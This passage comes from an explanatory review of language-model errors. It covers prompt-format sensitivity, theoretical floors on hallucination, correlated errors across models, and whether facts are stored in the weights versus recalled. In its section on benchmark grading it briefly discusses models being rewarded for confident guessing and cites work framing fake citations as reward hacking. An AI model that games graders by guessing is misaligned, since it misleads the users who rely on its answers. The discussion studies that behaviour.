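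A format can also change the answer by leaving the model no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares several ways of getting structured output on hard math problems. GPT-4o mini solved 60% when it could reason freely and 51% in OpenAI's JSON mode for developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell to 34% when the prompt instead spelled out a 1,774-character JSON layout. It fell to 10% when the software forced the model to reply with a function call, because the model filled in the call without writing out its reasoning first. GPT-4o did somewhat better with JSON instructions, solving 40%, compared with 56% when it reasoned freely. Neither model thinks before it starts its reply, and a model that does should lose less accuracy.

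*Composition Collapse* (2026) shows how easily the effect of a prompt's format can be confused with the effect of reasoning. It tests Qwen2.5-7B on 122 questions that require combining facts, using three prompts. The first asks for reasoning and an answer inside XML tags, the second asks for only an answer inside tags, and the third is plain text with no tags or request to reason. The first and third therefore differ in both format and whether the model reasons. Dropping the request to reason changed the final answer on most questions, and the two prompts without it agreed with each other more often than with the first, so the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the tags.

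Attention measurements also suggest that layout can change how a model processes a question. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a dictionary of keys and values and asked it to look one up. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Compared with a space, a newline raised the model's attention to the relevant key by 25%, where attention measures how much each earlier token contributes to the computation. In this task, a bad separator makes it harder for the model to find the answer, even though the answer is in the prompt.

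Asking for JSON can also make answers less varied. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models questions with many acceptable answers, in 31 categories. For the prompt "Pick a word.", the most common answer accounted for 41% of replies in ordinary chat and 64% when the prompt also requested JSON, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. Because these questions have no right answer, the study doesn't show whether JSON makes factual errors more common. If factual questions behave the same way, asking for JSON would seldom change which answer wins a vote, but it would make the answers agree more without making them more reliable.

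### Larger and newer models

Larger models aren't reliably steadier. In the separator experiment, Llama's spread on MMLU was 18 points at 8 billion parameters and 16 at 70 billion, while its spread on CommonsenseQA rose from 29 to 40. GPT-4o had the largest MMLU spread. In Mehta's data, the largest model was by far the steadiest, but Phi-4 was far less steady than the smaller Mistral 7B. Because Mehta's data include only one model per size and family, the effects of size can't be separated from those of training.

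Scoring also affects these comparisons. When Hua and colleagues used a judge to score answers on ARC-Challenge, all seven models, including the small open ones, had standard deviations of about two points or less. The commercial models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, varied at least as much as Gemma 2 9B. Much of the difference between models in other studies may therefore come from whether they follow instructions about the form of the reply.

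*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Eliav wrote a program to generate a book about 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, and laid out the same facts as Markdown, plain text, prose and tables. The models answered questions about excerpts of up to 512,000 tokens. They couldn't have learned the answers in training and had almost no chance of guessing them, so a correct answer almost always came from the text.

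Accuracy stayed near 100% in every layout until the excerpts reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell, and the gap between layouts reached 48 points for one model at 128,000 tokens. No layout was consistently best, and one that helped a model at one length could be the worst for another model or at another length. Close to their limits, the models mostly refused to answer, with refusal rates reaching 79% to 90%. No model invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the book. Refusals do less damage to a vote than wrong answers, since a user can discard them.

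In a separate experiment, Eliav gave the models 10 to 160 rules to follow in one reply. With 80 or more rules, no model followed all of them in any layout. Markdown did not reliably help any model, and the larger Qwen model did better with plain text. For four of the five models at 160 rules, moving the rules between the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and the user's message mattered at least as much as changing the layout.

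These results suggest that layout has little effect on recent models when the prompt is short and contains the answer. They don't show whether layout affects a model's recall of facts from its weights. *Brittlebench* found that prompt changes such as typos and padding made some current models inconsistent on standard tests, so the problem may not have gone away.

### Training on many formats

Training changes only the weights, so if it can make a model less sensitive to format, the sensitivity must be a property of the weights. Every copy of the model then handles the same formats poorly. Changing the format can still correct an error that the original format caused, which is one reason to vary the format when taking a vote among several answers.

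Sclar and colleagues found that the hidden states of Llama 2 7B clearly reflect a prompt's format. They ran 1,000 examples of each of 31 tasks through the model in ten formats, and trained a classifier to identify the format from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on every task.

Training on many formats may make a model less sensitive to format, but it matters which formats are used. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on data with randomly chosen separators, and the model remained just as sensitive. They suspect this was because the training prompts contained no worked examples, while the prompts that caused the problem did.

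Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, had more success with a broader kind of format. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each version. A model solves a version if it gets at least two of the three paraphrases right. They then compare two shares of the questions:

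robustness = (solved in all four versions) / (solved in at least one version)

Training GLM4-9B on all four versions raised the share of questions it solved in every version from 12.1% to 19.6% and robustness by 35%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone helped little and sometimes lowered robustness. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions was often enough for most of the gain.

The model learned to solve more of the questions, as well as to solve them more consistently. The share solved in every version rose by 62%, more than robustness did, so the share solved in at least one version must also have risen, by about 20%. Guessing makes the robustness figure hard to interpret. With four options per multiple-choice question, a model that guessed independently on every paraphrase would solve about 58% of the questions in at least one version without knowing any answers. Guessing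 therefore makes robustness lower than it would be if the measure counted only questions that the model knows.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, examines training a model on several phrasings of one prompt. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. For 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

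Sadrieh's main method discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction in which most phrasings adjust each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A variant discards adjustments at random and scales up the rest. When Sadrieh retrained models in full, these methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings with little loss of accuracy. Other approaches, including training on more phrasings, raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation. The thesis tests phrasing more than layout, so the gains may not carry over to separators or JSON.

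Training a model to be more consistent across formats without changing its average accuracy makes it easier to predict for a user who asks once, but could make it worse for a user who takes a majority vote across formats. Suppose a model gets each of ten two-answer questions right under 70% of formats. One attempt at each scores 7 on average, and a large enough vote scores 10. If training makes the model completely consistent at the same average accuracy, it will always get the same seven questions right, and a vote will also score 7. Sadrieh's methods reduce the variation without eliminating it, but when variation within questions shrinks and accuracy stays the same, some intermittent errors must be turning into repeated ones.

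## Facts missing from the weights or learned wrongly

Changing a prompt's wording or format can only bring out an answer that the weights can produce. Every copy of a model can only guess at a fact the model never learned, and will tend to repeat a false version if the model learned one. Statistical theory explains why even a very good model will lack some facts. It explains much less about facts learned wrongly, where the evidence comes mostly from comparing models with one another.

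### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from a rule that a model can learn from other examples. An arbitrary fact, such as their example of what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, doesn't follow from anything else in the training data.

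Kalai and colleagues define this formally. Each question has a set of possible answers, and the right one is drawn uniformly at random, independently of every other question. Knowing a million birthdays therefore doesn't help predict the next one.

They then show that generating right answers is at least as hard as recognizing them. Suppose someone uses the model to judge whether a date is a person's birthday. Since each person has 364 wrong birthdays, the judge accepts any date to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 and rejects the rest. The test is an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Apart from two corrections that are usually small, the model's error rate when it generates answers is at least twice its error rate as a judge.

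For a person who never appeared in training, the model should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is then right about the false half of the mix and wrong about the true half, an error rate of 50%. Doubling that gives 100%, which is close to how often a model that guesses among 365 dates is wrong.

### How single mentions set a floor

The overall error rate then depends on how many questions concern facts that the model never saw, which can be estimated from the training data. Suppose the data contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Ana's, three about Ben's, and one each about Carla's, Dov's and Emi's. If someone removes one of the ten at random, there is a 30% chance that the other nine don't mention the same person. So about 30% of new statements from the same source should concern someone who hasn't appeared yet. This is the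 Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing.

The model may have learned Carla's birthday perfectly from its one mention. The number of birthdays mentioned only once matters because it helps estimate how many people's birthdays are missing from the data.

With this estimate, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

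error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements that are the only one on their question, W is the number of wrong answers per question (the smallest such number, if it varies), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, with s at 20%, the terms in percentage points are:

| | 1 million statements | 100 million statements |
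|---|---|---|
| Share seen once | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2/W | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sample-size term | −11.8 | −1.5 |
| Floor, before subtracting δ | 7.7 | 18.0 |

With 10,000 statements, the sample-size term alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound is useless. With 100 million, the bound is nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

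The floor applies only when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. It would be much lower for a quiz about famous people.

### What calibration adds

Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often things are true. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The bound needs only a weak version of calibration, measured by δ. This is the difference between how often the model generates answers to which it gives a probability above 1/W and how often those answers appear in the text it is learning to imitate. Training on text prediction should make δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions by simply scaling those probabilities up or down.

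Without this condition, avoiding errors would be easy. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. If the training text nearly always gives the answer, though, that model's δ would be close to 1 and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

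Calibration also predicts the pattern of errors. A calibrated model spreads its guesses about an unseen birthday over the whole year, so its errors are scattered. If the model instead settled on one date for each unseen person, it would give high probabilities to answers that are right once in 365 times. In the example, δ would then be about 20 points, which is enough to eliminate the floor, but the model would still be wrong about nearly all those people and would repeat the same wrong date for each.

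Missing facts might produce more repeated errors in a finished assistant than in the base model it came from. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterward. Simhi's group also found that instruction tuning made a model more confident in its wrong answers.

### Objections to the bound

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. They expect real models to do worse than this ideal, so these simplifications shouldn't undermine a lower bound on the error rate. The assumption that right answers are random is riskier, because a pattern would let a model make fewer errors than the bound predicts. For example, the year a bridge opened isn't random if the text mentions its design or the road it carries.

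*Innovation* (2026), which restates and extends the 2023 theory, describes how Kalai and Vempala loosened a similar assumption. In both versions, some unseen statements may be up to r times as likely to be true as others, and the guarantee weakens as r grows.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 bound experimentally. They treated it as an equation to estimate how much the error rate depends on miscalibration and on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The coefficients varied substantially with model type, model capacity and the data. So even if the bound holds, it may not be much use for predicting a particular model's error rate.

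They also object that miscalibration (δ) depends on the true distribution of facts, which people often can't observe. Kalai and colleagues say δ is easy to estimate by comparing training samples with the model's output. Both claims can be right, since a developer has the training samples and an outsider usually doesn't.

The theory also leaves many missing facts unexplained. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they appear several times in training. Titles of publications usually do, so invented references must have another cause. It may be limited capacity, since the weights have to store much else. The same probably goes for trivia. In tests by Simhi's group, Llama 3.1 8B never gave the right answer to about 31% of TriviaQA questions, though most of those answers presumably appear on many web pages.

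### Grading that rewards guesses

The floor applies to base models, and later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Benchmarks that don't penalize wrong guesses discourage this. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine give no credit for declining to answer.

The size of this incentive depends on the type of question. Guessing blindly on 100 birthday questions earns about a quarter of a point on average, while guessing on 100 questions with four options earns 25 points. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing always beats declining on multiple-choice tests, but on open questions it does so only if the model has some information about the answer. The paper also notes that benchmarks affect models by influencing which ones developers release, a less direct pressure than a reward during training. Grading therefore explains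 guesses on multiple-choice tests better than it explains invented birthdays, unless the habit of guessing carries over from multiple-choice to open questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 3 points on average by answering. (They give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) The rule can't help much with a learned misconception, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer will still give it.

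Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to both the model's inability to retrieve the fact and the reward for guessing, but their analysis doesn't show how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply looks different in the two cases. The paper describes this comparison as a complement to the theory, which makes no prediction about it.

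### Three sources of wrong facts

Missing facts, misconceptions and outdated facts should leave different traces, both in repeated answers from one model and in the answers of other models.

| Source | Answers from one model | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from the training data | Scattered guesses | Different guesses |
| Common misconception in the data | The same wrong answer | The same wrong answer |
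| Outdated fact | An answer that used to be right | The same answer, or the new one if their data are more recent |

DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays fit the first row. So does another test by Kalai and colleagues, who asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave three different titles and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007, but he finished it in 2001. The title probably appears on several web pages, though, so the weights may lack it even if the training data contain it.

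But a missing fact doesn't always produce scattered answers. Suppose a model knows only the nationality of a minor French politician, and that 15% of such politicians were born in Paris and no more than 3% in any other city. A calibrated model asked for the birthplace will answer Paris in 15% of its samples at temperature 1. Paris will then be the most common answer in a large set of samples, and greedy decoding will return it every time. If the answer is wrong, the error looks like a misconception, even though nothing in the training data was false.

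The main evidence on misconceptions is the TruthfulQA result from Ganesh's group, in which most errors repeated across prompts. Kalai and colleagues list false statements in training data as a cause of errors but don't analyze them formally, because it seems obvious that a model trained to imitate text will reproduce the mistakes in that text.

Comparing models suggests that common misconceptions cause only some repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Llama was presumably trained on much of the same web text, so the overlap should be larger if widespread myths caused most of Qwen's repeated errors. But the overlap could also be low because Llama had learned the corrections as well as the myths, or because later training had removed the myths, which Kalai and colleagues say it can do for some misconceptions.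 Tan and colleagues suggest controlled experiments to find the causes.

The third row has the least evidence. Kalai and Vempala mention outdated data among the causes that other researchers have proposed, but their own proof assumes an unchanging world, so it doesn't cover facts that change. As a rough estimate, if 95 of every 100 statements in the training text name the previous holder of an office and 5 name the current one, a calibrated model would give the old name 95% of the time. A majority vote over five samples would then return the new name about once in 900 attempts.

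A model's training cutoff, the date when its data ends, can cause two kinds of error. If a fact changed after the cutoff, the model may repeat the old answer. If a question is about something entirely new, the model has no old answer to repeat, so its guesses should vary. Someone who suspects an outdated fact can check whether the wrong answer was ever true, or ask a model with a later cutoff the same question.

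### Errors that different models share

An error that survives every prompt in one model but not in another comes from the first model's weights. If many models make the same error, the cause may be shared training data or similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It uses models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. (Kim, Garg and colleagues are a different group from Kim, Gal and colleagues, who developed the re-elicitation test.)

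| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choices among wrong options | 13% | 33% |

Nearly all pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the regression for Helm, two models from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

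However, two models can agree more often than random choice would predict without having learned the same false fact. Suppose one of three wrong options is tempting and draws 60% of the wrong answers, while the others draw 20% each. Two models that err independently will then agree 44% of the time when both are wrong. For them to agree 60% of the time, the tempting option would have to draw about three quarters of the wrong answers.

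Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. More accurate models make fewer real errors, so these questions make up a larger share of the errors counted against them. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used only one answer from each model per question, so their data don't show which shared errors would persist if the questions were reworded.

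These results can be consistent with the 9.6% overlap because the two figures have different denominators. Tan's group counted all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. If Llama got a quarter of those questions wrong and gave Qwen's answer on two fifths of that quarter, the overlap would be 10% and the agreement on joint errors would be 40%. Tan's group also used free-text questions, which allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do.

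Models with different names may also share the same weights. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models, but independently trained models are unlikely to match so closely.

Shared errors limit how far one model can check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct when the grader had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. Agreement from a second model is still better evidence than another sample from the first, but the advantage seems to shrink as models improve.

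### Supplying or retraining the fact

Putting the fact in the prompt is the most direct remedy, since the model then only has to find it. Recent models did this almost perfectly in Eliav's experiment unless the excerpts were very long. Models sometimes contradict a text they have been given, though Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why they must, because someone can check the answer against the text and discard the answer if they conflict. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 improved more on this kind of error than on errors of general knowledge.

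Retrieval automates the search for the right text. According to Kalai and Vempala, it can help even if the database contains only the training data, because a database doesn't have the capacity limits that weights do. In the rewording tests, though, outside knowledge corrected only a minority of the errors that no paraphrase could fix, and retrieval made some answers less stable. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

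Further training can put a fact into the weights, so that in principle every copy of the model has it under every prompt. But the training can also damage other answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which simple fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Because the damage would also be in the weights, voting among copies of the retrained model might not remove it.

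Training can instead teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controls the trade-off between fewer wrong answers and accuracy. The experiments included competition math, where wrong answers often come from reasoning slips, so the effect on missing facts could be different.

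If such training worked perfectly on the ten scattered errors in the earlier 100-question example, the model would decline those questions. Its score would stay at 68.5, because the training wouldn't supply the missing answers, but its wrong answers would fall from 31.5 to 21.5. The 15 repeated errors would probably remain, because the model's confidence in those false answers would be too high for it to decline.

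## Facts stored in the weights but not recalled

A model that never gives a fact when asked directly may still have it stored in its weights. Steering experiments by Simhi's group suggested this, because adjusting a model's hidden states corrected some errors without supplying any facts. A different prompt or some reasoning may bring out a stored fact, but not a missing one.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimate how many wrong answers come from facts missing from the weights ("empty shelves") and how many come from stored facts that the model can't recall ("lost keys").

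### Separate tests for storage and recall

The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion, built a benchmark called WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in their training data. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

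- Two questions test storage. The model sees the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name comes next. In one version it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question asking for the bassist's name.
- Four questions test recall without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions ask for the band. One question in each pair keeps close to the article's wording, and the other uses everyday wording.
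- Four more repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times at temperature 1 without thinking and eight times with thinking. A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, not counting answers too vague to grade. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions without thinking, and as known if it passes all four recall questions.

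Because a pass requires a majority of right answers, it roughly predicts how a vote among samples of that question would go.

### Five profiles

The two tests, with and without thinking, sort facts into five profiles. The running example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

| Profile | Completes the article's text with "the Boardwalk" | Passes all four recall questions without thinking | Passes them with thinking |
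|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

In the fourth profile, a model might work out the answer from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues use "recall failure" only for facts that thinking doesn't recover. If the term is widened to include any encoded fact that the model can't give when asked plainly, the second profile is a recall failure too.

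These are the shares of facts in each profile, in percent, for five of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
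| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the tested facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts even though it encodes them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. Thinking reduces these shares to 11% and 12%. Three quarters of the facts that GPT-5 doesn't know even with thinking are encoded.

Larger Gemma 3 models directly recall a larger share of the facts they encode. The share rises from 6% in the 1B model to 24% at 4B, 37% at 12B and 47% at 27B. Recall failures do make up a larger share of all facts in the 27B model than in the 1B model, but mainly because the larger model encodes over five times as many facts. Calderon and colleagues, who report these figures, conclude that making a model bigger increases what it stores without necessarily improving what it can recall, which seems too strong.

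The definitions also create some of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, but as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question, of either kind, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, much like the strongest models in the table, even though recall was no harder for it than storage. In practice, models tend to pass or fail the questions about one fact together, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap, but the figure of a quarter to a third is probably too high for someone who asks one question in one direction. GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed the plain question in its natural direction about one time in six.

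The encoding figures are also specific to this kind of fact. Wikipedia's opening paragraphs are among the most copied texts on the web, and the researchers dropped every fact for which they couldn't write unambiguous questions in all the required forms. The study gives no evidence that GPT-5 encodes 95% of the birthdays that appear once on an obscure page, the kind of fact that the theory of single mentions concerns.

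The researchers judge whether a fact is "encoded" from the model's behavior, because the companies behind the strongest models don't release their weights. A model that finishes a sentence correctly may have memorized the wording without storing the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. It may also have guessed correctly, since a hundred words of context narrow the options considerably, though the researchers tried to pick answers that nobody could guess. Conversely, a model that learned a fact from a different text may fail both storage questions.

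### Rare facts

The researchers used an article's page views as a stand-in for how often its facts appear in training data, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Popular pages | Unpopular pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The gap between popular and rare facts is 21 points for recall and 5 points for encoding, and other strong models show the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the difficulty with rare facts now lies in recalling them. That is right as a count of lost answers. But encoding on this benchmark is so close to 100% that its gap can't be large, and rarity raises the failure rate proportionally more for encoding than for recall. Rare facts are eleven times as likely as popular ones to be missing from the weights (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as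 likely to fail recall once encoded.

### Reversed questions

Models often learn a fact in one direction and fail to give it in the other. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to say what B is, which Berglund and others named the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this wording is imprecise, because a fair test pairs a relation with its proper inverse, and swapping the two names doesn't always produce one. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many right answers. Calderon's question-writing procedure therefore adds the director's name to the question.

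GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Of the facts the largest models didn't know, they missed 40% to 50% only on the reversed questions and another 15% to 30% in both directions.

When the same reversed questions came with four options, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on them than on the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to produce it in one. But a model that sees "Oasis" among the options could check it in the direction it learned, by recalling where Oasis first played. It would then pass the multiple-choice test without storing anything under "the Boardwalk".

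Experiments on training support this more cautious reading. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) taught models invented facts, most of them in both directions, and held back the reverse of some. Models trained in the usual way, by predicting the next token, scored near 0% on the reversals they hadn't seen. Two other training methods, which hide words and make the model fill them in from both sides, scored 86% and 45% on facts about fictional celebrities. But these methods worked only when the model practiced producing the name that a reversed question asks for. When the researchers never hid that name in training, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test.

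The researchers then compared the trained models' internal states and found that the state for a fact was about as far from the state for its reverse as from those for other facts. A simple classifier couldn't reliably tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with something else. They conclude that the two directions behave like separate entries. Their test would miss a more complicated link, and the models are small (340 million and 4 billion parameters). If the conclusion holds for large models, they get some reversed questions wrong because they stored the fact in only the other direction. GPT-5's 74% would then reflect how often web text states a fact in both directions.

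A model that can say where a band first played may still fail to answer "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" Its answers to the first question can't be counted directly as votes on the second, because the two questions have different answers. Rewording the second question ten times doesn't change its direction. Asking the model to list Manchester bands and say where each one first played would reverse it.

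### No effect of wording on average

Calderon and colleagues also compared the article-like wording with the everyday wording. They ran 104 tests, covering 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of questions, and found no significant difference in any. Yet the paraphrase studies found many individual questions whose answers change with the wording.

Both results can be true because the 104 tests compare overall pass rates, which can stay level while individual answers change, as happened on Med-HALT.

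| | Passes everyday wording | Fails everyday wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes article wording | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Fails article wording | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |

The pass rate is 75% with either wording, so comparing the rates shows no effect. But the wording determines the outcome for 300 facts, or 15% of them. The study's definition counts all 300 as not known, so these flips can contribute to the recall failures.

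The tests could also miss a modest difference in the averages. With 2,000 facts and pass rates near 75%, the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 1.4 points if the comparison ignores the pairing of questions. The researchers corrected strictly for running 104 tests, so if only one pair of wordings differed, the gap would have to be around five points to be significant.

The re-elicitation test also finds far more flips because it needs only one right answer from hundreds of attempts, while Calderon's test requires most of eight samples to be right.

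### Supplying the first token

A much smaller hint than the surrounding article can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue with greedy decoding. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and two other English question sets, and excluded single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer.

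The cue corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. It also made some right answers wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of 4,628 errors and made 5.5% of the right answers wrong, which is about five corrections for each right answer lost.

It is hard to tell how much of this is recall and how much comes from the first token acting as a clue. As Sok and colleagues note, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris without knowing. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 points on average. This rules out the idea that any first token would work, but a correct token could still beat a random one if it served only as a clue.

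For their second check, they listed the most likely first tokens for each question without the cue, stopping when the tokens together held 95% of the probability. In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the list included a correct start to the answer, but the model chose a different one. The cue corrected 54% of these errors and 40% of the rest, so about half of all its corrections came from cases where a correct start was already on the list. In those cases, the cue mostly helped the model choose among likely candidates.

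The other half needs a stricter control, so the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. They gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer, and kept only pairs in which the model had found the two starts about equally likely. If the first token were only a clue, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence. The four models in this experiment continued the right start more confidently 60% to 67% of the time. Those rates would result if a model recognized the right start in a fifth to a third of cases and had no preference in the others. This share may be an overestimate, because matching questions by answer type doesn't remove partial knowledge. A model that knows only that a politician was French will prefer a French-looking start over a Japanese one.

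The multilingual results also suggest that the cue helps less when it reveals less of the answer. Gemma 3 27B gained 20 points from the cue in English but only 7 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

So the range of a fifth to a half is best read as an upper limit on the share of errors that come from starting a known answer wrongly. The cue also can't be used directly, because supplying it requires knowing the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and kept the completion it was most confident in, two thirds of the questions had a right completion among the 36, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. The search helped about as much as beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers.

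### Right answers that a thousand samples never produce

A probe on the hidden states can also reveal stored facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, included the greedy answer, and added the right answer if it hadn't come up.

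In one study, researchers measure a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which a scoring method ranks the right one higher. External scores use only the model's probabilities for text, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that the researchers trained on other questions. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

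Gemma 2 9B, asked which company produces the Volvo B58, gives these scores to some of its answers:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |

The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and a vote over the model's answers would return BMW by a wide margin. Including two other wrong answers from the model gives eight pairs of answers to rank. The generation probabilities rank three of the pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

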